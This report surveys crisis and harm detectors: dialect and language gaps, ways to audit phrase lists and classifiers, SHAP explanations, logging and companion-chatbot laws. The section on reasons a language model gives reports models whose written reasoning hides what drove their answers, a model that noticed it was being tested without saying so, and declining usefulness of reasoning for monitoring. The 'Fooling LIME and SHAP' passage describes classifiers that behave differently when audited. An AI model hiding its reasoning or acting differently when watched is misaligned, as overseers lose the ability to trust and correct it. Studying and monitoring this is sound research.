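NSFW-T flagged nearly three times as many harmless requests in Chicano English as in Standard American English, but half as many in Jamaican English. OpenAI's service flagged at most about 0.25% of harmless requests in any dialect, but it caught about 15% fewer harmful requests in Jamaican English than in Standard American English.

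To separate the effect of dialect from that of unfamiliar spelling, Kim and colleagues added typing errors to the standard requests until they differed from the originals about as much as the dialect versions did. The errors hardly changed NSFW-T's false alarms, so dialect features probably caused its gap. For OpenAI's service, typing errors alone produced more than half of the drop found with Jamaican English.

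Adding dialect data to training seemed to remove almost all of the difference in false-alarm rates. When Kim and colleagues trained a classifier with NSFW-T's design only on Standard American English, its false-alarm rate on the dialects differed from the standard rate by an average of 11.5 percentage points. When 1% of the training data was in dialect, the average difference was about 0.1 points. But GPT-5.4 wrote the dialect requests for both training and testing, and no native speakers checked them. The classifier may have learned GPT-5.4's version of each dialect, and real speakers vary much more.

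Language models also show bias against some dialects, which could affect detectors built from these models. In *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026), all ten models had more negative associations with African American English in roommate scenarios, and nine of ten did in neighbour scenarios. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) reports significant bias in 117 of 120 combinations in a decision task. Neither result measures whether a model flags more harmless messages or misses more crises.

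### Larger gaps between languages

Sabadin and colleagues tested a word list and four learned models in 11 languages, using sentences from *HateCheck* and its multilingual version. The harmful sentences contained no slurs, swearing or explicit insults, and the harmless ones resembled hate speech, for example by negating or quoting it.

The table shows results for the HurtLex word list and two guard models released in 2025. The Hindi sentences use Latin letters, as much informal Hindi online does.

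| | English | German | Arabic | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list: harmless flagged | 53% | 31% | 4% | 0% |
| Word list: hate missed | 61% | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B: harmless flagged | 26% | 31% | 29% | 20% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B: hate missed | 9% | 16% | 63% | 77% |
| PolyGuard: harmless flagged | 61% | 65% | 69% | 57% |
| PolyGuard: hate missed | 1% | 6% | 16% | 40% |

All three detectors raise the fewest false alarms in Hindi, but each also misses at least as much hate in Hindi as in any other language in the table. False alarms alone therefore don't show which speakers the detectors treat best.

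A larger model helped most in languages where the smaller one already did reasonably well. Across nine of the languages, the average AUC rose from 0.65 for the smallest Qwen3Guard to 0.81 for the 8B version. In Arabic it rose only from 0.55 to 0.59, and in Hindi it stayed at 0.54, barely better than guessing. Native speakers could tell harmful sentences from harmless ones in both languages, with a balanced accuracy of about 86% in Arabic and 92% in Hindi.

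Both guard models were tested on a task other than their main one, which is judging requests to a chatbot. All three researchers work for or advise a company that sells detectors based on behaviour instead of vocabulary, the approach their paper favours. Still, the tests and models are public, so other researchers can repeat the work.

The best current detectors correctly recognize far more harmless language than the classifiers of 2019 did, and OpenAI's service shows that a learned detector can avoid flagging text merely for its dialect. In the newer tests, the remaining gaps are often in how much harm the detectors miss, and users are less likely to notice a miss than a mistaken flag. The older and newer studies used different messages, so comparing them can't show how much any gap has narrowed.

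### What a reader can see in a word list

HurtLex did worse than chance on the English sentences, flagging 53% of the harmless ones but only 39% of the hateful ones. It made these errors because many of its matches came from identity words such as "gay" and "black", which appeared in both kinds of sentence. Sabadin and colleagues chose sentences that are especially hard for a word list, so HurtLex would do better on openly abusive messages.

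Reading a keyword list can reveal this kind of bias before anyone uses the list. For example, if a school's monitoring list contained "gay" or "lesbian", a parent could see that a pupil writing about coming out would trigger an alert to a school official. Dixon and colleagues needed thousands of test sentences to measure the same kind of bias in a neural network.

Deleting these words would make the list miss more cases, because they also produced most of its correct flags on this test. A longer list was no better. When the researchers put back the very common words they had removed, misses in English fell from 61% to 46%, but false alarms rose from 53% to 70%.

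Reading a keyword list does not show how often each group uses the words on it. In Davidson and colleagues' data, a reclaimed form of a racial slur appeared in 2.25% of Black-aligned tweets and 0.15% of white-aligned ones. A rule that flagged the word would apply identically to everyone but flag 15 times as large a share of Black-aligned tweets as of white-aligned ones.

Omissions are even harder to see, because a reader can't notice that a dialect's expression for wanting to die is missing without already knowing the expression. HurtLex has Hindi entries, but they are in Devanagari, the usual Hindi script, so none of them matched a sentence in Latin letters. A Hindi speaker could read every entry and find nothing wrong, even though the detector never flags Hindi written in Latin letters.

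Filters can also make later detectors worse. According to *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025), filters that remove harmful text from training data disproportionately remove text by or about minorities. Language models then have fewer examples of minority dialects to learn from. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) reports that African American language makes up as little as 0.007% to 0.18% of documents in major datasets.

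### Signs of depression that depend on race

Adding data from the missing group may not be enough if the group expresses distress differently or does not express it in the text at all. In *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race*, Rai, Stade and colleagues (2024) studied the Facebook posts of 868 Americans, half Black and half white, who had completed the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire. The two groups were similar in age and gender.

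Earlier research had linked depression to frequent use of "I", "me" and "my". In this study, white participants used these words more as their depression became more severe, but Black participants did not. The same was true of five groups of related words, including ones about worthlessness and not belonging.

Black participants also used "I" words more often overall. A rule that flagged frequent use would therefore tend to flag more Black people without depression, but would be no more likely to flag those who had it.

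Trained models had similar trouble. The table shows the correlation between each model's predictions and people's questionnaire scores, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The word model used short phrases, word categories and topics, and the other used embeddings from the transformer BERT.

| Model and training data | Tested on white users | Tested on Black users |
|---|---|---|
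| Words, white users | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Words, Black users | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| BERT, white users | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| BERT, Black users | 0.16 | 0.06 |

Training on Black users' own posts did not help. The best correlation, 0.39 among white users, accounts for only about 15% of the variation in their depression scores, and a correlation of 0.13 accounts for less than 2%.

This result weakens any claim that either type of detector is safer for under-represented speakers. A readable list built from the published markers would have worked mainly for white users, and so would a classifier, even one trained on equal amounts of data from each group.

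De Freitas (2024), in *Do "Black individuals" really display no linguistic markers of depression?*, replied that Facebook posts are public, and that people who expect prejudice may disclose depression only in private conversations. Messages to chatbots and therapy apps might therefore contain clearer signs of it. De Freitas also noted that BERT was trained on far less text than newer language models, which might interpret Black users' posts better.

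Both objections are reasonable, and the study measured depression rather than crises. Writing "I want to kill myself" to a crisis line is a much stronger signal than using "I" frequently. The findings apply more to detectors that infer risk from general style than to those that look for direct statements.

### Crisis calls in Arabic

*Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls* (Ma, El Hachem and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on calls to Lebanon's national suicide prevention line. Software at the helpline transcribed the calls and removed names, so no recordings left the building. Operators had noted callers' answers to a standard set of questions about suicidal thoughts. A call counted as high risk if the caller had considered a method, had some intent to act or had a specific plan.

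The study used 383 calls. The test set for high-risk detection contained 60 of them, including 18 high-risk calls. Without extra training, AceGPT 70B, a model designed for Arabic, flagged none of the 18, but it was 70% accurate because the other 42 calls were not high risk. After fine-tuning on the helpline's calls, it flagged 12 of the 18 and raised three false alarms.

The researchers also translated every transcript into English. The next table shows how many of the 18 high-risk calls each model found after fine-tuning on the original or translated transcripts.

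| Model | Arabic original | English translation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 5 | 9 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 8 | 13 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 | 16 |
| AceGPT 8B | 6 | 14 |
| AceGPT 70B | 12 | 12 |

Four of the five models found more high-risk calls when the calls were translated into English, probably because they were trained on much more English text. But part of the improvement may be due to thresholds, as in the SafeUT comparison. The 14B model's recall rose from 44% to 72% after translation, while its AUC fell from 0.88 to 0.82.

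The sample is too small to establish that translation is better. For the best model in each language, the 95% intervals for recall run from 44% to 84% in Arabic and from 67% to 97% in English. All the models are also several generations old.

Translation left 29 of the 438 transcripts incomplete or badly formed, and the researchers excluded those calls from both versions. A working helpline could not exclude such calls, so its recall with translation would probably be lower. As in the SafeUT chats, the operator's questions may also have given the models an easy clue.

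The study did not test a phrase list. An English list cannot match Arabic script. A service could translate the list, but a literal translation may not match how people in Lebanon speak, and HurtLex, which was translated from an Italian list, caught none of the Arabic hate in the test described above. The service could instead translate the messages into English, but the list's recall would then depend on whether the translations used its phrases.

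Testing only in the standard form of a language can also hide lower detection rates in its dialects. Kim and colleagues found that OpenAI's moderation service caught 31.9% of harmful image requests in standard German but 24.1% in Bavarian. The drop from Modern Standard Arabic to Egyptian Arabic was smaller, from 27.7% to 25.2%.

### Why results by dialect are rare

Ma and colleagues note that nearly all research on suicide risk in text is in English. Even the Israeli hotline Sahar, which answers in Hebrew and Arabic, has published an analysis of only its Hebrew chats. Crisis studies that report recall by dialect seem even rarer than those in languages other than English. A review that Rai and colleagues cite found no study of mental illness on social media that accounted for any demographic feature beyond age and gender.

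Services often don't know which dialect a person speaks, and guessing it from their messages creates another sensitive record. Small samples are an equally serious obstacle. Cerebral's check on patients aged 18 to 21 covered only about 40 crises.

Comparing many small groups also produces gaps by chance. Sabadin and colleagues calculated that if a detector's true error rate is 10% in each of ten groups, and researchers test 100 cases per group, the highest and lowest measured error rates will differ by about nine percentage points on average.

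As with tracking recall over time, it takes about 200 true crises per group to reliably detect that recall is 90% for one group and 80% for another. The invented service receives 50 true crises a month from minority-dialect speakers, so it would need four months of messages.

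## What an auditor can check in each kind of detector

An auditor might be a regulator, a court's expert, an academic or a worried parent. They mainly want to know five things about a detector: what its owner intends it to flag, why it flagged or missed a particular message, what it will always catch, whether it has changed, and how often it errs. The table lists the best evidence on each that is available to an auditor with full access.

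| | Phrase list | Weighted words | Fine-tuned classifier | Instructed language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended flags | The entries | The labelling instructions and the weights | The labelling instructions, if anyone kept them | The written policy |
| Reason for one flag | The matching entry | Each word's exact contribution | An estimate from a separate method | The model's stated reasons, which may not be the real ones |
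| Guaranteed catches | Any message that contains an entry, unless an exception cancels it | Whatever a calculation from the weights can prove | Only the exact messages somebody has tested | None, if repeated runs can differ |
| Changes | A line-by-line comparison of two copies | A comparison of the weights | A comparison of files, which reveals a change but not its effect | Edits to the policy, though a hosted model can change without one |
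| Error rate | Labelled messages | Labelled messages | Labelled messages | Labelled messages |

Anyone who has a phrase list and its older copies can work out everything in the table except the error rate. Inferring the owner's intentions takes some care, because a list that contains "pills" will flag people who ask about headache pills, and an auditor can't tell from the entry whether the owner wanted that.

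A fine-tuned classifier contains no written definition of what it is meant to detect. Cerebral's labellers, for example, counted "I'm so depressed" as a crisis. An auditor who had the trained model but not the labelling instructions would have to discover this by testing.

### What a set of weights can guarantee

With a weighted word model, an auditor can work out whether a phrase will always raise a flag. They assume the worst case, a message that contains the phrase along with every word that has a negative weight. If b is the constant, W is the total weight of the words in the phrase, N is the total of the negative weights and t is the threshold, the phrase always raises a flag when:

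b + W + N > ln(t / (1 − t))

The weighted word model in the five-message example has a constant of −5 and a threshold of 1/21, so the right-hand side is −3.0. Its negative weights, for "exam", "brother" and "not", add up to −2.3. "Kill" and "myself" have a combined weight of 4.5, so a message with both words scores at least −2.8 and the model always flags it. "Suicidal" has a weight of 4, so a message with that word can score as low as −3.3, and the model can miss it. For example, it would miss "I'm suicidal and not ready for my exam, please keep this from my brother".

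The auditor can find this failure without seeing any real messages. But in a model with hundreds of weights, the worst case may be a message nobody would write, and few phrases will pass the test. If the model uses tf-idf scores, each word also counts for less in a long message, which makes guarantees even harder to give.

Nobody can do this calculation by hand for a transformer, but an auditor can insert a phrase into 1,000 varied messages and check whether the classifier flags them all. If it does, it probably misses fewer than 0.3% of similar messages, though those misses could still include an important one.

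### Why error rates need labelled messages

An auditor can't tell from a phrase list how many people in crisis use words that aren't on it. To find out, the auditor has to read messages that the detector did not flag, and crises are so rare among these that the auditor would learn almost nothing from a small sample.

The invented service's classifier catches 450 of the 500 crises, and the other 50 are among the 97,560 messages it does not flag. An auditor who reads 1,000 of those messages at random has about a 60% chance of finding no crisis. By a common rule of thumb, when n checks find nothing, the upper 95% limit on the true rate is 3/n, which is 0.3% here. At that rate, the classifier would have missed 293 crises and its recall would be 61%, so the auditor could not tell this detector from a much worse one.

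An auditor can find missed messages more easily with a learned classifier than with a phrase list, because the classifier scores every message. The auditor can read more of the messages just below the threshold, where misses are likely to be most common, and correct for the uneven sampling afterwards. They would still need to read some messages with very low scores, since coded language may score that low. A plain phrase list doesn't rank unflagged messages, so the auditor needs a second detector to help choose which ones to read. The Ash team used a language model judge for this.

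Outsiders can measure some of a detector's errors without seeing inside it, if they can send it messages. *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (2025) reports such a test of AutoMod, the moderation tool on the streaming site Twitch. On some datasets, AutoMod let through up to 94% of hateful messages. When the researchers added slurs to these messages, it removed all of them. It also blocked up to 89.5% of harmless messages that used sensitive words in educational or empowering ways. The researchers could therefore tell without access to AutoMod's rules that it relied heavily on slurs.

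### Reddit's AutoModerator

Reddit offers a good test of whether readable rules stay understandable in practice. Its volunteer moderators write rules for a program called AutoModerator. *ModSandbox* (Song, Lee and colleagues, 2022) reports that AutoModerator removed about 103.6 million posts and comments in 2021, or 58.9% of everything that moderators removed. Each rule has one or more checks and an action. A check might look for listed words in a post's title, or for a new account, and the action might be to remove the post.

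For *Human-Machine Collaboration for Content Regulation* (2019), Jhaver, Birman and colleagues worked as Reddit moderators for over a year and interviewed 16 others. MIT Technology Review's *Reddit’s automoderator is the future of the internet, and deeply imperfect* (2019) describes Automoderator's strength as catching listed words "without fail". But Automoderator also removed posts that quoted an offensive remark by Donald Trump to discuss it, and the users who wrote them had to ask moderators to restore them.

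Jhaver and colleagues found that AutoModerator saved moderators work, but that moderators needed better tools for checking how their keyword rules performed. Frantz (2020) notes in a summary of the study that some communities left the bots to a few people because the bots were so complicated, sometimes with bad results.

Song and colleagues interviewed five moderators and found that the moderators could not predict what a new rule would do. Two of them tested rules by posting messages from fake accounts, but a few invented posts are a poor substitute for real ones. The moderators also had trouble finding wrongly removed posts, because they had to search the log or wait for the writer to complain.

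Two of the five had trouble working out which part of a post had triggered which rule, even for a single removal. One said that the tool had "picked out comments that I can't figure out what's the word". He wrote a reason into each rule so that it would appear in the log next to the removal. His rules were readable, but with many running at once he needed a record of which one had been triggered.

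The problem seems likely to affect any large list with exceptions, although five interviews are not much evidence. Song and colleagues built a tool that runs a draft rule over a community's existing posts, uses an embedding model to suggest likely mistakes, and highlights which part of the rule matched. Ten moderators who tried it wrote more precise rules.

### Published rules on top of a classifier

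The social network Bluesky combines a classifier that outsiders can't inspect with rules that they can. The classifier, run by a company called Hive, scores each image for many kinds of content, and open-source rules turn those scores into Bluesky's warning labels. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) tested the public rules on 336 posts that Bluesky had labelled. The rules flagged 311 of them (92.6%), so outsiders could reproduce most of the decisions.

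The researchers then took the 336 most similar image posts that had no label. The rules flagged 47 of them, which suggests that the public code does not fully match the live system. Neither Bluesky nor the rules had flagged the other 289. Not all of those needed a label, but in 14 posts, 38.9% of those analysed for causes, the researchers traced the miss to a kind of content that Hive had scored at least 0.80 but no rule covered.

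Bluesky can fix a gap like that by adding a rule. When Hive gives a harmful image a low score, an auditor can't find the reason in the public rules. A crisis service could likewise publish its thresholds and the action it takes above each one, while keeping its classifier private. An auditor could then check whether the service acted on its scores, but not whether the scores were right.

### Explaining a classifier at a German crisis line

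Thomas, Lucht and colleagues (2025), in *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence Text Classifier for Suicidality Prediction*, tried to make a transformer's decisions easier to follow. They used 1,348 chats from krisenchat, a German crisis service for young people. Three trained raters sorted the chats into no suicidal thoughts, suicidal thoughts, and "advanced suicidal engagement", meaning the person had at least considered a method. They compared the transformer with a simpler neural network that gives each word the same embedding in every context.

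| | Transformer recall | Transformer precision | Simpler network recall | Simpler network precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No suicidal thoughts | 100% | 97% | 86% | 61% |
| Suicidal thoughts | 65% | 71% | 69% | 59% |
| Advanced engagement | 72% | 69% | 28% | 67% |

The transformer's average AUC was 0.89, against 0.77 for the simpler network. Nearly all of its mistakes were between the two suicidal groups, and it rated only about 1% of suicidal chats as not suicidal. Confusing the two groups would matter little for a service that alerts a counsellor to both.

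These results are probably inflated. The team used accuracy on the test set to decide when to stop training, so the test chats influenced the model. They also duplicated chats from the rarer groups until all three groups were the same size, which increased the test set from 337 chats to 420. The precision figures would not hold if the groups occurred in different proportions. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that they may have overstated the gain over the simpler network, because they did not try adding tf-idf scores or a dictionary to that network.

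The paper also reports an AUC of 0.85 with a 95% interval from 0.97 to 0.86, which is an error because the interval should contain the AUC. The code is public, but outsiders can't redo the calculation because the chats are private.

To explain individual decisions, the team used SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations), a post-hoc method that gives each word a share of the score. Imagine revealing the words of a message to the classifier one at a time, in every possible order. A word's SHAP value is the average change in the score when that word appears:

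φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of words, S is a set of words that does not include word i, v(S) is the score when the classifier sees only the words in S, and the sum covers every such set. The values for all the words add up to the message's score minus the score with no words revealed. A 200-word chat has about 10⁶⁰ possible sets, so software has to estimate the values.

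In a SHAP analysis, the features that pushed chats towards "suicidal thoughts" included self-reference, negation, low self-esteem and isolation. For advanced engagement, they also included absolute words, lethal methods and injuries. These features match earlier research on suicidal language. However, Rai and colleagues found that the use of "I" words was associated with depression in white participants but not in Black ones, so an auditor should test whether a classifier that relies on self-reference works less well for some groups.

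### How word-by-word explanations can mislead

Very different detectors can produce the same SHAP values. The table shows the scores that three invented detectors give to messages with the words "goodbye" and "tonight".

| Words in the message | Adds the words up | Needs both words | Needs either word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Goodbye" only | 0.4 | 0 | 0.8 |
| "Tonight" only | 0.4 | 0 | 0.8 |
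| Both | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| SHAP value of each word when both appear | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the detector that requires only one of the two words would flag a message asking what's for dinner tonight, and the other two would not. All three produce the same explanation, however, for a message that contains both words. An auditor could tell them apart by deleting one word and rerunning each detector, but only with access to the detectors.

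People can also read one explanation in two ways. In Thomas and colleagues' invented example chat, a writer misspelt the German for "broke up", and SHAP gave the misspelt word little importance. The researchers first cite this as evidence that the model copes well with typing errors, and later, in the study's limitations, as evidence that it does not fully capture misspelt words. Comparing the model's scores for the misspelt and corrected chats would have helped to settle the question.

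The team invented the example because it could not publish real chats, so outsiders have never seen an explanation of a real decision by this model. Thomas and colleagues also warn that explanations based on single words may miss effects that depend on the order of a conversation.

Methods such as SHAP test a model on altered inputs, and a dishonest developer can exploit this. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues built classifiers that used only race to classify real records but switched to a harmless feature when an input looked artificial. The harmless feature often ranked as the most important in the explanations. Their data came from tables rather than messages, but an auditor who receives only a company's explanations has no protection against the same trick.

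Some classifiers have part of the explanation built in. *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022) describes a model whose first stage picks out phrases and whose second stage makes the decision using only those phrases. An auditor can be sure that the rest of the message did not directly affect the second stage, but still can't see why the first stage, which is itself a learned model, picked those phrases, or why they led to that decision.

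### Reasons that a language model gives

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, the policy-reading classifier described earlier, can be downloaded, so an auditor can keep a fixed copy and rerun old decisions. A service that uses a model on another company's servers may lose the ability to do this when the company updates or withdraws the model.

OpenAI's own test of gpt-oss-safeguard showed that an auditor cannot tell from a written policy what the model will do with a given message. The model's written reasons may not explain its decision either. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues put hints about the answer into multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. A crisis detector could likewise flag a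 message partly because of the writer's dialect but give hopelessness as its only reason.

Those models date from early 2025, but newer ones may be harder to check. In December 2026, Lindsey reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey also reported that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. This difficulty could affect a detector that sorts short messages even more than a model working on long problems, because the detector may need little written reasoning.

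An auditor can test a model's stated reason for flagging a message by editing the message. If the stated reason is that the person mentioned a date, the auditor removes the date and runs the model again. If the model still flags the message, the date was not necessary. The reason might still be partly true, since a message can contain two signs of danger, either of which would be enough to flag it.

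Another approach is to translate a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, into words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a language model to do this. One copy describes a set of activations in text, and the other tries to rebuild them from the description alone. The closer the rebuilt activations are to the originals, the more information about them the description must contain.

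The team used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases where the model believed it was being tested but its output did not mention this. The researchers had to check such findings with other methods because training rewards descriptions that help rebuild the activations, but does not explicitly reward them for being true or readable.

According to Lindsey, Anthropic already runs monitors on its models that build on tools of this kind, but the tools are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence. Anthropic developed them to catch misbehaviour by models, not to find users in crisis. The tools need access to a model's activations, which outside auditors of a commercial chatbot rarely have, although the team released trained versions for some open models.

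### What to keep in the log

An auditor who investigates a missed crisis months later depends on what the service recorded. A useful log includes the detector's score for each message, the threshold at the time, the versions of the keyword list, model and policy, how much of the conversation the detector saw, and what the service did next. If the detector is a model that generates text, the log also needs the settings that control randomness.

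An auditor can use such a log to distinguish failures that look identical to the user. If a message from someone in crisis scored 0.03 against a threshold of 0.048, the classifier scored it too low. If it scored 0.60 and no banner appeared, something after the classifier failed. Outsiders can't tell why the ChatGPT Health banner disappeared when researchers added laboratory results, but OpenAI should be able to with records like these. A record of thresholds would also explain why Cerebral's published setting doesn't match its number of false alarms.

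The lawsuit *Raine v. OpenAI* illustrates what an auditor can and cannot learn from a classifier's scores. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. Their complaint alleges that OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 181 with scores above 50% and 23 above 90%. It also alleges that the system scored the last photograph he sent at 0% for self-harm risk and never ended a conversation. OpenAI denies responsibility and told the court that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

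If the alleged scores are correct, the detector detected danger in many of the messages, and the main question is what OpenAI had decided to do at each score. Alerting a person to every message scored above 90% would have produced 23 alerts, and a 50% threshold would have produced 181. But the detector appears to have missed the danger in the photograph.

The alleged scores don't show which thresholds applied at the time. If someone computed them afterwards with a later version of the moderation model, they might also differ from the original scores. An auditor would need the original log or a copy of the exact model version that was running.

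Detailed logs also create a privacy risk. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* warns that companies may have to keep sensitive mental health information to meet new safety laws, which could conflict with their privacy obligations. A service could delete the messages and keep only scores and versions. An auditor could then check whether the service acted on its scores, but without the messages could not rerun the detector on them or judge whether a score was reasonable.

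### What the law requires

The California, New York and EU laws described here don't require a detector that people can read. The two American laws require companies to look for suicidal users and refer them to help. Only the EU law requires error rates.

California's SB 243, *Companion chatbots* (California Legislature, 2025), applies to chatbots that can meet a user's social needs. The company must have a protocol that refers users to a crisis service if they express suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and it must publish details of that protocol on its website. It must also use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", which the law does not define. A tested phrase list or a tested neural network could plausibly qualify, but a company that had never tested its detector would find it harder to argue that it complied.

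From July 2027, companies must also send California's Office of Suicide Prevention a yearly report with the number of crisis referrals they showed and a description of their protocols. The number of referrals is a poor measure of how well a detector works. If the invented service shows a referral for each flag, its classifier produces 2,440 referrals and reaches 450 of the 500 people in crisis. A detector that caught only 50 crises and wrongly flagged 2,390 harmless messages would produce the same total. The law limits the report to the listed information, so a company that wants to disclose its recall must publish it elsewhere.

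An earlier draft of the law would have required regular third-party audits and a published summary of the findings, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. The final law has no audit requirement, but it lets people injured by a violation sue for at least $1,000 per violation. The company's logs could become evidence in such a lawsuit.

New York law requires companies that offer AI companions to make "reasonable efforts" to detect suicidal thoughts and self-harm and to refer users to a crisis service (New York State Senate, *Prohibitions and requirements*, 2025). That section sets no standard of accuracy, but the law defines self-harm as intentional self-injury "with or without the intent to cause death" (New York State Senate, *New York Senate Bill S3008C*). A detector that looked only for suicidal intent would therefore be too narrow.

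MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* counts about a dozen states with such laws by mid-2026. Oregon's and Washington's take effect on January 1, 2027 (Mayer Brown, *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws*, 2026). Both states require companies to publish their yearly protocol reports on their own websites (Morgan Lewis, *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions*, 2026). Washington also requires protocols for identifying eating disorders (MultiState, *Pacific Northwest States Pass Companion Chatbot Legislation*), so a company that relied on a list of suicide phrases would need to extend it.

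Article 15 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online intermediaries, except small ones, to publish a report at least once a year on any automated content moderation, including "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error". Under Article 42, platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must give these indicators for each official EU language, which could reveal gaps between languages like the one Sabadin and colleagues found. Article 37 also requires these large platforms to undergo a yearly independent audit, and Article 40 lets regulators make them explain the design, logic and testing of their algorithms.

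When a platform removes a post, Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires it to tell the user whether software detected the content, but not which word or score triggered the detection. The act also doesn't specify how to calculate the software's error rate. A company could report the share of its removals that users successfully appealed, which would reveal some false alarms but no misses.

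It is unclear how much of this applies to crisis detectors in chatbots. The act covers services that carry or store what users provide, and it defines content moderation as action against content that is illegal or breaks the service's terms. A banner offering a helpline number may fall outside that definition.

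## When a readable detector should be preferred to a more accurate one

In several of the comparisons above, the detector that people could read caught fewer crises, so a service may have to choose between readability and recall. Researchers in medicine and criminal justice have argued for years about when to accept a less accurate model because people can understand it. Much of that debate applies to crisis detectors, though some of the best arguments on each side are weaker when the data are messages.

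### Rudin's argument

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for readable models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). A black box is a model too complicated or too secret for people to follow.

Rudin assumes that people need to check high-stakes decisions and combine a model's score with facts the model lacks. American courts use COMPAS, a secret commercial formula, to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The formula ignores how serious the current charge is, and a judge who doesn't know this can't adjust for it.

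The next premise is that post-hoc explanations can't replace a readable model. An explanation that matched the model perfectly would be the model, so any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. The SHAP examples in the previous section show how this can happen with messages.

Rudin argues that readable models often perform just as well. COMPAS can use more than 130 factors, but three short rules based on age, sex and past offences had similar error rates on data from one Florida county. Rudin attributes this to limited data, which usually allow many different models to fit about equally well. The larger and more varied that group of models, the more likely it is to include a readable one.

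Readability can even improve accuracy. In Rudin's work on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The team improved performance much more by interpreting the results and correcting the data.

If all three premises hold, a black box brings extra risk and no benefit.

### Whether readable models keep up on text

Rudin limits the claim about equal performance mainly to structured data with meaningful features, such as a person's age or number of arrests. Rudin accepts that the choice of algorithm matters for images and speech, which computers receive as pixels and sound files. Text falls somewhere in between, because words mean something to a reader, but a word like "suicidal" can suggest danger in one message and its absence in another.

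On structured data, a readable model can be nearly as accurate as a complex one. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) reports a difference of 1.4 percentage points between an interpretable model for allocating donated kidneys and a more accurate complex model. Simple models can also do well on some texts, as a linear regression on essay topics did with college admissions essays in *Algorithmic Tradeoffs, Applied NLP, and the State-of-the-Art Fallacy* (2025). But that result may not carry over to crisis detection, because a crisis may appear in only one sentence, while an essay's topic runs through the whole text.

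The crisis studies give mixed results. Word counts ranked the SafeUT chats almost as well as a transformer did, but the Israeli hotline's lexicon detector found far fewer suicidal callers than the best transformer. Rudin would probably object that researchers put less work into simple baselines than into their own methods, and the hotline's lexicon detector did receive only five numbers per chat. A stronger readable model might have closed part of the gap. Still, a short set of rules seems unlikely to recognise an indirect message that shares no words with earlier ones.

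Newer papers that favor readable models acknowledge that these models can be less accurate. *Machine Learning for Medicine Must Be Interpretable, Shareable, Reproducible and Accountable* (2025) warns that a black box can hide biases until they cause errors in practice, but accepts that simple scoring rules may be inaccurate on complex data. *Transparent AI* (2025) expects a larger accuracy gap where patterns are subtle.

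A service that finds its phrase list inadequate can try a readable learned model before an opaque one. *Assessing Detection of Children With Suicide-Related Emergencies* (Edgcomb, Tseng and colleagues, 2023) compared software with clinicians' reading of 600 emergency visits by children. A standard list of diagnostic codes missed 28.9% of the visits that involved suicidal thoughts or self-injury, and the visit reason that nurses recorded on arrival missed 53.9%. Learned models caught significantly more, and one of the two types tested was a logistic regression with readable weights. The study used hospital records rather than conversations, but a service with labelled messages can try the same kind of model.

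### The case for tested performance

*The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) sets out the opposing view of the philosopher Alex John London before replying to it. London argues that patients need treatments and diagnoses that work, and calls a blanket preference for simpler models "simply a lethal prejudice". Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they still aren't sure why lithium stabilises mood. The same argument applies to a crisis service, where a readable phrase list does not help the people it misses.

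The philosopher Maya Krishnan's *Against Interpretability* (2020) argues that people usually want interpretability for some further purpose, such as justifying a decision or preventing discrimination, and can often achieve that purpose in another way. For example, a service that wants to know whether its detector fails Arabic speakers can measure recall on Arabic messages.

The computer scientist Marzyeh Ghassemi and two colleagues criticised post-hoc explanations in a 2021 article. According to *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025), the article accepts that such explanations help people study a model in general, but doesn't accept that they help with individual patients. A doctor often can't tell whether the explanation of a single prediction makes sense. In a 2020 talk described in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, Ghassemi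 said that doctors need to know when a model is likely to be wrong, and recommended aggressive audits for bias.

Rudin and Ghassemi agree that explanations of a black box's individual decisions are unreliable. Rudin concludes that people should build readable models, while Ghassemi puts more weight on auditing and on knowing a model's limits. Babic and Cohen (2024) share these doubts and argue against requiring explanations by law, partly because explanations often can't reveal the actual reasons for a decision or support a judgement about blame.

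### What testing leaves out

Tests cover only the cases that someone thought to include. For instance, nobody could have written a test for the private symbols that one Ash user invented. Someone reading a phrase list wouldn't have known about the symbols either, but could have seen that the list covered nothing like them.

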